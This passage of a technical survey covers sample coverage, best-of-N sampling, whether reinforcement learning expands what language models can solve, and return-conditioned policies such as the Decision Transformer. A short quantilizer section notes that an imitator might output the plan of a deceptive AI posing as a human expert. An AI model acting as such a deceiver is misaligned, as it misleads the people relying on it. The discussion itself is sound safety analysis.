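where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a whole response. Despite the name, lower values are better. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.02, then 2% of the source's responses are at least 100 times rarer under the model than under the source. KL divergence is the mean of the log of the same ratio.

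The two driving policies A and B show why $N$ matters. It snows on one day in 100. Policy A copies the dry drives exactly but gives each snow drive a probability of $10^{-200}$, while policy B copies the snow drives and gives each dry drive a tenth of its true probability. A's coverage profile is 0.01 for every $N$ from just above 1 up to $10^{200}$. B's is 0.99 for $N$ up to 10 and zero above 10. If a perfect checker can pick out the demonstrator's drive from several samples, A succeeds on 99% of days however many samples it draws. B succeeds on 11% of days with one sample but overtakes A at 44 samples.

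Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues compare it with any reference policy $T$ on a task with rewards between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M(T\|Q)$ is at most 1/2 and $N\ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, its expected reward falls short of $T$'s by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M(T\|Q)+\varepsilon$. For $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 922 samples are enough.

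They also prove that, for every $N$, there is a reward on which best-of-$N$ falls short of $T$ by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}(T\|Q)$. This reward counts only the responses that the model produces at least $2N$ times less often than $T$ does, so the chance that $N$ draws from the model include one is at most half the chance that a single draw from $T$ is one. Good coverage is therefore necessary only for the worst possible reward. On a real task, many lines of reasoning may lead to the right answer, and a model can succeed with one that $T$ seldom uses.

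A good profile relative to the training data helps only if the data contain good responses. If the source answers correctly 10% of the time and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}(P\|Q)=\varepsilon$, the guaranteed loss is about $10\varepsilon$. The profile excludes prompts and responses outside the source's support, so it does not constrain what a model does when an operator requests a return that does not appear in the data.

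### Why KL divergence predicts too many samples

A low KL divergence does imply good coverage. Let $t=P/Q$. Its average under $Q$ is 1, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\mathbb E_Q[t\log t]=\mathbb E_Q[t\log t-t+1]$$

The last bracket is never negative, so leaving out all responses with $t<N$ can only lower the average. On the remaining responses the bracket is at least $t(\log N-1)$, and the average of $t$ over them is $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. For $N>e$ this gives

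$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\|Q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\log(N/e)}$$

Bringing the bound down to $\varepsilon$ takes $N = e^{1+\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples. KL divergence adds up over a sequence, so a model that is 0.01 nats from the source at each token has a divergence of 1 nat over 100 tokens. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $N$ is then about 60,000. Over 1,000 tokens the divergence is 10 nats, and $N$ is about $7\times10^{43}$.

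Chen, Huang and colleagues show that this growth can occur even in a class of softmax models with a single parameter. For any method that selects a model from the class using $n$ sequences of length $H$, there is a source in the class for which the divergence is at least $H/4n$ with probability at least 1/4. They also show that the bound on coverage is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions. However, the models that training selects can have much better coverage than the bound implies.

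Their simplest example is a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.001. With probability 0.61, a dataset of 500 tosses contains no heads. Maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy, then gives heads probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001 for every $N\ge2$, because heads is the only outcome whose probability the model underestimates.

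This works for other coins too. A coin with a probability of heads above 0.006 would produce 500 tails in a row less than 5% of the time, so an outcome that is absent from the data is usually one that the source seldom produces. If heads is common enough to appear many times, its estimated probability is very likely at least half the true one. In both cases, the outcomes whose probability the model greatly underestimates make up little of what the source produces. But the model trained on 500 tails never produces heads, so it doesn't help someone who specifically wants heads.

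### Why training finds models with good coverage

Assuming realizability, the main theorem extends the coin result to sequence models. Let $\hat Q$ be the model with the lowest cross-entropy on $n$ independent sequences. For $N\ge8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\|\hat Q)\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

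Here $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal N(\alpha)$ measures the size of the class by the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class agrees with one of them to within $\alpha$ on the log probability of every response. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term reflects outcomes missing from the data, as in the coin example, and depends only on how many models differ by large factors. Sequence length does not appear explicitly, though $\mathcal N$ can grow with it.

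Coverage improves faster than cross-entropy because a model that covers many sequences badly is unlikely to have the lowest loss on the training data. Suppose a candidate makes 1% of the source's sequences at least 1,000 times too rare. Among 10,000 training sequences, about 100 will be of this kind. Each adds at least $\log 1000$, or 6.9, to the candidate's total log loss relative to the true source, for a total of about 690. Moving the freed probability to the other sequences reduces the loss by at most about 100 in expectation, so the candidate would match the source only on an extremely unlikely training sample.

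This argument depends only on the number of badly covered sequences. KL divergence also depends on how badly the model covers each one, which can grow worse with sequence length.

The theorem applies to the exact minimiser of the training loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified language model with fixed features, one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can give a coverage profile that worsens in proportion to sequence length. Dividing the gradient by its size removes this dependence.

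Realizability also matters. In one of their constructions with only two candidates, the first is never wrong by more than a small factor, but training has at least a one in four chance of selecting the second, which gives some responses far too little probability. To avoid this, they propose a tournament. For each candidate and each rival, it counts the recorded responses to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability as the candidate does. It then selects the candidate whose largest count against any rival is smallest.

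### Lower loss, fewer solutions

Training can continue to reduce KL divergence while coverage gets worse. Chen, Huang and colleagues showed this with a transformer that learned to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. Only one node led onward in six of these layers, but in the other two a path could go through either an odd or an even node, so each graph had four valid paths.

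A program generated the demonstrations, choosing the node whose parity matched the layer number in 90% of the graphs and the opposite node in the other 10%. The correct rule depended on the parities of half the nodes in the graph, which was too hard for the model to work out at this stage. The team first trained the model on a broader set of 512,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on this mixture for 50,000 steps. KL divergence fell throughout. The coverage profile improved until about halfway through fine-tuning, then worsened as the model lost the rarer rule.

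A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that the model has learned both paths but cannot identify which rule applies, and compares an even split with the 90/10 split that minimises the loss.

| Probability given to the rarer rule's path | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ | Success with 1 sample | Success with 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 82% | 97.2% |

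The model with the lower loss is better for a user who samples once, but worse for a user who samples 12 times and can check the results. In the experiment, the tournament selected a checkpoint with a higher best-of-$N$ success rate than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 16 to 24. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. Another 5% offered two nodes in half of the layers, and the right choices followed a parity rule that the model failed to learn. In the remaining 1%, the demonstrator chose at random among 16 paths. Over 16 training runs per length, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ ended at about the same level for all three lengths.

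The hard graphs can become harder to solve while the profile stays stable. A model that guessed evenly at each choice would find the demonstrated path with probability 1/16, 1/256 or 1/4,096, depending on the length. $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ counts all three as failures, so it stays the same even though the number of samples needed for those graphs grows exponentially with length.

### Can reinforcement learning find new solutions?

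Researchers also dispute what reinforcement learning adds to a language model that already produces some correct answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Researchers measure the result by pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

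Pass@$k$ is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over problems, so a change to the model can raise it for small $k$ and lower it for large $k$, or the reverse. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 held-out problems.

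| Reinforcement learning steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a set of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model did not solve. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. Distillation, which trains a model with cross-entropy on a stronger model's answers, did raise the whole pass@$k$ curve.

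Some correct answers in mathematics are lucky guesses, so the team read the base model's reasoning on hard problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems the model solved, at least one sample reached the answer by valid reasoning.

A softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, so the limit cannot be that some sequences have zero probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training of this kind cannot reach outputs whose starting probability is exactly zero, but a softmax model has no such outputs. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that with an astronomically large $k$, even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

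Their tests also used a temperature of 0.6 and top-$p$ sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Dropping the other tokens can make an answer impossible to sample even though the softmax gives it non-zero probability.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Todd Zhou (2026) explains how training can lose rare solutions. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.01, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 92.3% of the time. GRPO, a common training method, scores each answer by its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Updates on other problems still change the shared weights, which can make the rare solution even less likely. If training used exact expected rewards instead of small samples,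 it would always raise the probability of a correct answer.

In a study of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost solutions to problems that the base model rarely solved. Zhou preserved more of these solutions by leaving such problems out of the reward training and penalising changes from the base model on them. This improved both pass@1 and success over many samples compared with ordinary GRPO.

A model can also gain new solutions while its average score falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. A non-trivial fraction became solvable early in training, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256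 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

They argue that one success in eight samples means a problem is solved for pass@256, because $1-(7/8)^{256}$ is almost exactly 1. But one success is weak evidence that $p$ is near 1/8. A problem with $p=0.002$ produces at least one success in eight samples 1.6% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 40%.

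Likewise, 256 failures don't show that the model can't solve a problem. If $p=0.001$, all 256 samples fail 77% of the time, and a second set of 256 samples from the same model would have a 23% chance of containing at least one success. Even without any training, some problems would therefore appear newly solved and about as many newly lost.

The changes in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) are too lopsided for that explanation. Across five models, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 samples, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these, and the total unsolved fell to 350, which implies that they failed only 38 problems that the base models had solved. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning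 lowered it by 0.5.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues trained the model on 20 problems near the limit of its abilities, using a stronger model's solutions, before applying reinforcement learning. The gains therefore show that a little outside data can make new problems solvable, which agrees with the distillation result.

The effects of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely between models. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the teacher-guided method produced. On AIME 2024, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 from 53.3% to 36.7%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly describes how longer training runs, called ProRL, kept expanding the set of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks but levelled off on others.

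Two papers from late 2026 add evidence about the mechanism. *LUMOS* (2026) found that 7-billion-parameter models scored 74.3% on unseen school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, against 17.8% after supervised training. The advantage was much smaller at 32 billion parameters. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning builds reasoning ability in the smaller models and mainly makes sampling more efficient in the larger ones. But either effect could produce a gap in single-sample accuracy, so the gap can't show which one occurred. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the distribution of outputs rather than the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

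Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes existing solutions easier to sample and rare ones harder to sample, but the results do not establish a fixed limit. Most of the evidence comes from short training runs on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Sampling from the best part of an imitator

The same arithmetic applies to the quantilizer, a cautious optimiser proposed by Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. This can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most $1/q$. With $q=0.01$, an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 probability under the quantilizer. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers using an imitator of human behaviour as the base, with a prompt that asks for the work of a good and capable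 person.

Jermyn doubts this adds much safety. A smaller $q$ gives more capable outputs but moves further from ordinary human behaviour, and the imitator may produce something no human would, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. The selection is also inefficient, since picking from the top 1% takes about 100 samples and gives only $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of selection. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than the imitator itself. Another notes that the guarantee fails if the harm from a single action has no upper limit.

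A third commenter points out that if the training data include rewards, an operator can build a quantilizer by conditioning on a reward in the top 5% of those observed. If the model conditioned exactly, no trajectory would become more than 20 times as likely as before. This limit does not apply when an operator requests a return higher than any the source can produce, because $q$ is then zero.

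## What theory requires when a high return is requested

Conditioning on a high return selects among outcomes, which depend on the environment as well as on the actions, whereas a quantilizer selects only among actions. A policy trained by conditioning on return can therefore copy decisions that led to high returns only through luck. Even a perfectly trained policy performs well only if the environment, the data and the requested return meet certain conditions.

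### Reweighting the data policy

The formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy follows from Bayes' rule. We can write the probability that the data policy $\beta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then earns return $g$ in two ways, starting with either the action or the return:

$$\beta(a\mid s)\,P_\beta(g\mid s,a)=P_\beta(g\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

Dividing by $P_\beta(g\mid s)$ shows that the ideal policy multiplies $\beta(a\mid s)$ by $P_\beta(g\mid s,a)/P_\beta(g\mid s)$. An action becomes more likely than in the data if taking it raises the probability of the requested return, and an action that $\beta$ never takes keeps probability zero. The policy is undefined for a return that $\beta$ never earns from $s$. For continuous returns, where any exact value has probability zero, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with probability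 densities.

### Three conditions for meeting a request

In their Theorem 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the ideal policy earns the return the operator requests if three assumptions hold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode has $H$ steps, and $f(s)$ is the return requested in state $s$.

- Return coverage: from every starting state, the data policy earns the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
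- Near-determinism: after any action, the reward and next state differ from fixed, predictable values with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- Consistency: each request equals the previous one minus the reward received, as in a Decision Transformer run.

The expected return $J(\pi_f)$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb E[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2$$

The deterministic case shows where the bound comes from. The probability that the policy takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_H$ is

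$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\frac{P_\beta(g_t=f(s_t)\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_\beta(g_t=f(s_t)\mid s_t)}$$

If $a_t$ determines the reward and next state, the chance of earning $f(s_t)$ after $a_t$ equals the chance of earning $f(s_{t+1})$ from $s_{t+1}$. Each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator. This leaves the data policy's distribution over action sequences, restricted to those that earn the requested return, so the policy meets the request every time.

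Randomness breaks this cancellation. It can increase a numerator by as much as $\epsilon$, and the formula then divides that numerator by a probability as small as $\alpha_f$. Such errors can occur at each of $H$ steps, and each can reduce the total reward by up to $H$. For 100 steps and a return found in 1% of trajectories, the bound on lost reward is about 1 point out of 100 if $\epsilon$ is one in a million. If $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand, the bound is 102, which is more than the 100 points available to lose.

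The cancellation also requires the data policy's later choices to depend on the past only through the state. If several policies produced the data, the state may have to include the whole history, as Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

In a deterministic problem, the theorem implies that requesting the best achievable return produces the best policy if that return has positive probability in the data. The data source must therefore produce optimal trajectories at least occasionally.

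### How a high request selects luck

Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions, and the data contain each equally often. Action $a_1$ always earns 0.99. Action $a_2$ earns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise earns nothing. If the operator requests 1, the ideal policy takes $a_1$ with probability

$$0.5\times\frac{0}{0.5\times0.01}=0$$

It always takes $a_2$ and earns 0.01 on average, while the data policy earned 0.5. More data cannot help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. Making the environment more nearly deterministic by reducing the chance of winning, $\epsilon$, does not help either. The requested return has probability $\alpha_f = \epsilon/2$ in the data, so $\epsilon/\alpha_f$ is 2 however small $\epsilon$ becomes.

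The bound approaches zero if $\alpha_f$ stays fixed while $\epsilon$ shrinks. In a related result, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the policies and values of several methods conditioned on returns or goals change continuously, in a particular mathematical sense, as the environment approaches determinism. It also gives explicit estimates of the change.

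In this example, the operator can fix the problem by requesting 0.99. In another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no request fixes it. Action $a_1$ now returns 1 with probability 0.99 but makes up only 1% of the data, while action $a_2$ returns 1 with probability 0.01 and makes up the other 99%. Each action accounts for half of the recorded returns of 1, since $0.01\times0.99=0.99\times0.01$. Requesting 1 therefore makes the policy choose each action half the time, for an expected return of 0.5, although always choosing $a_1$ would give 0.99. The only other recorded return is 0, and requesting it makes the policy choose $a_2$ almost every time.

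### Errors from limited data

A trained model only approximates the ideal policy. Theorem 2 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds the resulting loss. It requires return coverage in every state, not just at the start, and it adds an assumption of bounded occupancy mismatch: the ideal policy visits no state more than $C_f$ times as often as the data policy does. If $L$ is the average KL divergence from the ideal action probabilities to the trained model's, over the states and returns in the data, then

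$$J(\pi_f)-J(\hat\pi_f)\;\le\;\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

$C_f$ accounts for the gap between the states in the data and the states the new policy visits, and $1/\alpha_f$ accounts for the larger errors that training can leave at rare returns. One factor of $H$ reflects the reward at stake, and the other reflects the effect of early mistakes on later states. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality.

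These factors multiply, so with 10 steps, $C_f=2$ and $\alpha_f=0.1$, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 reward point only if $L$ is below about 0.0000001. For a finite class of policies with bounded log probabilities, the part of the bound due to limited data shrinks as the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. Another term remains if no policy in the class matches the ideal one.

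Liu and colleagues' policy requests the highest return recorded from each state, so they need return coverage only for that return. They also require the data to cover the states that the best stitched policy visits. Requesting the highest recorded return removes the need to guess a good request, but that return may be very rare.

### When useful requests are exponentially rare

Rare returns can require an enormous amount of data even if the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a four-state problem. From $s_1$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, where the agent can earn 1 per step, while $a_2$ leads to $s_3$, where it can earn only 0.5. In both states the agent has to keep choosing $a_1$ to collect the reward. The data policy chooses $a_1$ with probability 0.1 per step in $s_2$ and 0.5 in $s_3$.

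A return of $k$ takes $k$ rewarded steps in $s_2$ or $2k$ in $s_3$. Leaving out constant factors, its probability is $0.1^k$ after $a_1$ and $0.5^{2k}=0.25^k$ after $a_2$. A request for $k$ therefore favours the worse action by a factor of $2.5^k$, which is about 98 for a return of 5 and 9,500 for a return of 10. The choice at $s_1$ gets worse as the requested return rises to $H/2$, the most that $s_3$ can yield. Above $H/2$, the ideal policy chooses $a_1$ and goes on to collect the reward. But the data policy earns such a return with probability at most about $10^{-H/2}$, so it takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories to observe one, or 10 billion with 20 steps.

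Dynamic programming needs only individual transitions. About one trajectory in 20 contains a transition where $a_1$ earns 1 in $s_2$, and the value of repeating $a_1$ can be computed from those transitions.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also varied return coverage in a simulation. They recorded random walks that drifted towards the top right of a plane with a central goal region, then scored the same walks with different reward functions. One function gave a reward of 1 for each step in the goal and −1 for each step in a surrounding ring. Because the ring was larger than the goal, a walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. The policies performed well when the reward instead decreased gradually with distance from the goal. The states and actions in the data were the same in both cases, so the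 difference came from the returns.

### Carrying information from low returns to high ones

The factor $1/\alpha_f$ covers the worst case, in which all of a model's errors occur at the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues remark that a small and sufficiently structured class of policies could do better, because low-return trajectories could then help determine how a policy acts at high returns. This is one possible advantage over cloning only the top few percent of trajectories, which discards the rest.

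This transfer is an assumption about generalisation, and the four-state problem shows how it can fail. Suppose the model's scores at $s_1$ are linear in the requested return. For whole-number returns below $H/2$, the log odds of $a_2$ in the data rise by $\log 2.5$ with each extra point, so the model can fit these choices exactly. With 20 steps, extending this pattern to a requested return of 11 gives odds of about 24,000 to 1 in favour of $a_2$, though only $a_1$ can lead to that return. Correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss, because returns that high are so rare.

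In the earlier three-state problem, sharing a slope between states helped prediction at an unseen return because the pattern at low returns happened to hold at that return too.

### What imitating successes optimises

If the operator cares about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests, return conditioning reduces to imitating successful trajectories. Russo identifies the optimisation problem that this solves. Let $V(s)$ be the data policy's probability of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its probability of success after taking action $a$ there. Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy

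$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose the agent uses $\pi_+$ for one step and then returns to $\beta$. Its probability of success is

$$\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\frac{Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)}=V(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)}$$

The relative improvement is therefore $\mathrm{Var}[Q]/V^2$, which Russo calls action-influence, $\mathcal I(s)$. It measures how much the data policy's random choice of action affects success. It also equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one:

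$$\chi^2(\pi_+\|\beta)=\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)^2=\mathcal I(s)$$

Now let $d(s)$ be the expected number of visits to $s$ in the data, and $d^+(s)$ the expected number in successful trajectories. Russo proves that $\pi_+$ solves

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\beta)\le\sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal I(s)$$

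The objective is a first-order estimate of the improvement in success, and the constraint limits how far the policy may move from the data. Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning solve problems of the same form, except that their users choose the limit, whereas here the data determine it.

Variance is never negative, so $\pi_+$ succeeds at least as often as the data policy from every state, even in random environments. In the example where $a_1$ makes up 1% of the data, conditioning on success raises the success rate from about 0.02 to 0.5, still well below the optimal 0.99.

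When success conditioning fails, it hardly changes the policy. If two equally common actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, the new policy chooses them with those same probabilities. Its success rate is 0.50005, up from 0.5, while the best policy would reach 0.505. The chi-squared constraint also tightly limits how much more likely a rare action can become. With a limit of 1, an action with a one-in-a-million probability can rise to only about 0.001, whereas the same limit on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old would allow about 0.095.

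The guarantee applies only if success matches the operator's real objective. Asking for a return of exactly 1 lowered the expected reward in the choice between a certain 0.99 and a 1% chance of 1, because the better action never counted as a success. Russo solves this by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labeling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return. In that example, the success-conditioned policy then takes the safe action 99% of the time and earns about 0.98.

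A stricter definition of success can still speed up learning. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. One has an average reward of 0.9 and varies little, while the other 99 average 0.5 and tend towards extreme rewards. Counting only rewards above a moderately high threshold as successes improves the policy more than the random labels do, because the best action reliably exceeds the threshold. At very high thresholds, the volatile actions exceed it more often than the best action does, and the policy becomes worse than the data policy.

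Russo bounds the difference in success rate between a trained model $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_+$ by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the model's total cross-entropy on successful trajectories exceeds the minimum. $M$ measures how much more often $\pi_+$ visits a state than the successful trajectories did, and it equals 1 if transitions are deterministic, as in text generation. The bound contains neither $H^2$ nor $1/\alpha_f$, but rarer success still means more trajectories must be collected. If 1% succeed, collecting 1,000 successes takes about 100,000 trajectories.

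### Removing luck from the request

Another approach in random environments is to replace the return with a target the agent can control. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that an ideal conditioned policy reliably achieves a recorded goal only if knowing the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A high return usually does not meet this condition, because it is evidence that the environment was favourable.

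ESPER sorts trajectories into clusters. It trains the cluster labels to help predict actions but not the next state, then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its cluster. A lucky gamble therefore gets the average return of all similar gambles. The ESPER paper compares the best performance of each method on three tasks, scaled so that 1 is the highest possible expected return.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
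|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER does not account for random rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return. They condition on a learned code for the future instead of on a return. Training penalises any information in the code about rewards and next states beyond what the history and current action reveal. At run time, the method samples many codes and chooses the one with the highest predicted return.

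Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's expected return then equals the prediction, assuming that training is exact and that the code has positive probability in the data. In the two-action problem with no useful request, their method performed optimally, while ordinary return conditioning chose each action equally often. On a slippery grid, their method performed about the same as a Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good policy, and better when the data were poor. They acknowledge that the method does not solve stitching.

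Later tests of ordinary return conditioning in random environments gave mixed results. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) found no clear relationship between requested and achieved throughput in a simulated warehouse, even for requests near the median. In a pricing simulation with random demand, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimal return, a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0%, and behaviour cloning without returns earned 96.8%. The requests therefore made little difference. When 90% of the recorded prices were chosen at random, both return-conditioned policies fell to 86%, while cloning stayed at 95% or more.

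### What dynamic programming requires instead

Dynamic programming averages over chance when it estimates values, so it does not need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen request. Its guarantees make stronger demands on the network. The relevant function is $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning approaches it by repeatedly applying the Bellman update

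$$(\mathcal BQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Realizability here means that the network class contains $Q^*$. Bellman completeness also requires the class to contain $\mathcal BQ$ for every function $Q$ in the class. A larger network can represent more updates, but it also adds functions whose updates the class must contain.

| | Return conditioning | Dynamic programming |
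|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nearly deterministic | Can be random |
| Request | Must equal or approximate the best achievable return | None |
| Data | Must cover the states the ideal policy visits and the requested return from them | Must cover the states and actions of the best policy |
| Network | Must represent the ideal return-conditioned policy | Must represent value functions and their Bellman updates |

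In Theorem 1, Zhou and colleagues show how much the network requirements can differ, using a family of deterministic problems with $3u+3$ states and two actions. The best policy takes one action up to state $u$ and the other from then on. Two neurons can represent $Q^*$ because it follows simple lines, but the rewards zigzag between even and odd states over a range of length $u$.

If Q-learning starts from a network that outputs zero everywhere, its first update is exactly the reward function, so a Bellman-complete network must be able to reproduce the reward function's zigzag. Each ReLU neuron adds one bend to the output, which can account for at most two of the $u-2$ changes in slope. A two-layer network for Q-learning therefore needs at least $(u-2)/2$ hidden neurons. For $u=160$, which gives 483 states, the minimum is 79. The return-conditioned policy needs only 16 hidden neurons for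 any $u$. In the training data, each suboptimal action occurs with only one return-to-go, and a few simple rules identify these cases.

The data favour return conditioning because three quarters of the trajectories come from the optimal policy. In the accompanying experiment, the operator requests exactly the optimal return, and the return-conditioned network uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. With 16 neurons, this network reached the optimal return at all ten problem sizes from $u=16$ to $u=160$. Q-learning never did better than always taking the same action, even with $4u$ neurons.

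This experiment doesn't show that a shortage of neurons caused the failure, since $4u$ is more than eight times the theorem's minimum. That minimum is only a necessary condition, so Bellman completeness might still have failed at the larger size, or training might have gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in a maze with continuous states and some optimal trajectories in the data. Return conditioning earned between 90 and 113 across five network sizes, while Conservative Q-Learning never earned more than 38.

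## Benchmark experiments on combining recorded trajectories

Researchers test stitching by dividing a task into parts and recording trajectories that each contain only some of them. A policy that completes the whole task must then have combined parts from different trajectories. The conclusions such a test can support depend on how the task was divided and whether the dataset lacks complete solutions.

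### A maze with a detour

Zhou and colleagues built a maze in which a policy moves a ball from a start S to a goal G. Half of the recorded trajectories reach the goal by a long detour. The other half go from S to a point M and never reach the goal. The best route, from S to M to G, joins a short trajectory to the last part of the detour. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the reward at each step is higher when the ball is closer to the goal, so a quicker route earns more. The recorded returns average 40.7, and the highest is 71.8.

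| Method | Average return | Standard deviation over four training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | 34.8 | 24.9 |
| Cloning the best 10% of trajectories | 54.0 | 9.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.2 | 4.1 |
| MOPO (value learning in a learned simulation) | 77.9 | 41.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues' model-based method | 91.5 | 7.1 |

The Decision Transformer's score of 57.2 lies between the mean and the best recorded return, which is consistent with the mixture assumption but only weak evidence for it. The two kinds of trajectory are equally common, so if the detours return about 71.8, the others must average about 9.6. A policy that took the detour just over three quarters of the time would then average 57.2, but other proportions would match any other score between 9.6 and 71.8, so this test was unlikely to contradict the assumption.

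Cloning the best 10% of trajectories scored nearly the same as the Decision Transformer. Those trajectories should all be detours, so the cloned policy probably had no other kind to mix with them. The Decision Transformer may therefore have taken the detour every time but followed it inaccurately.

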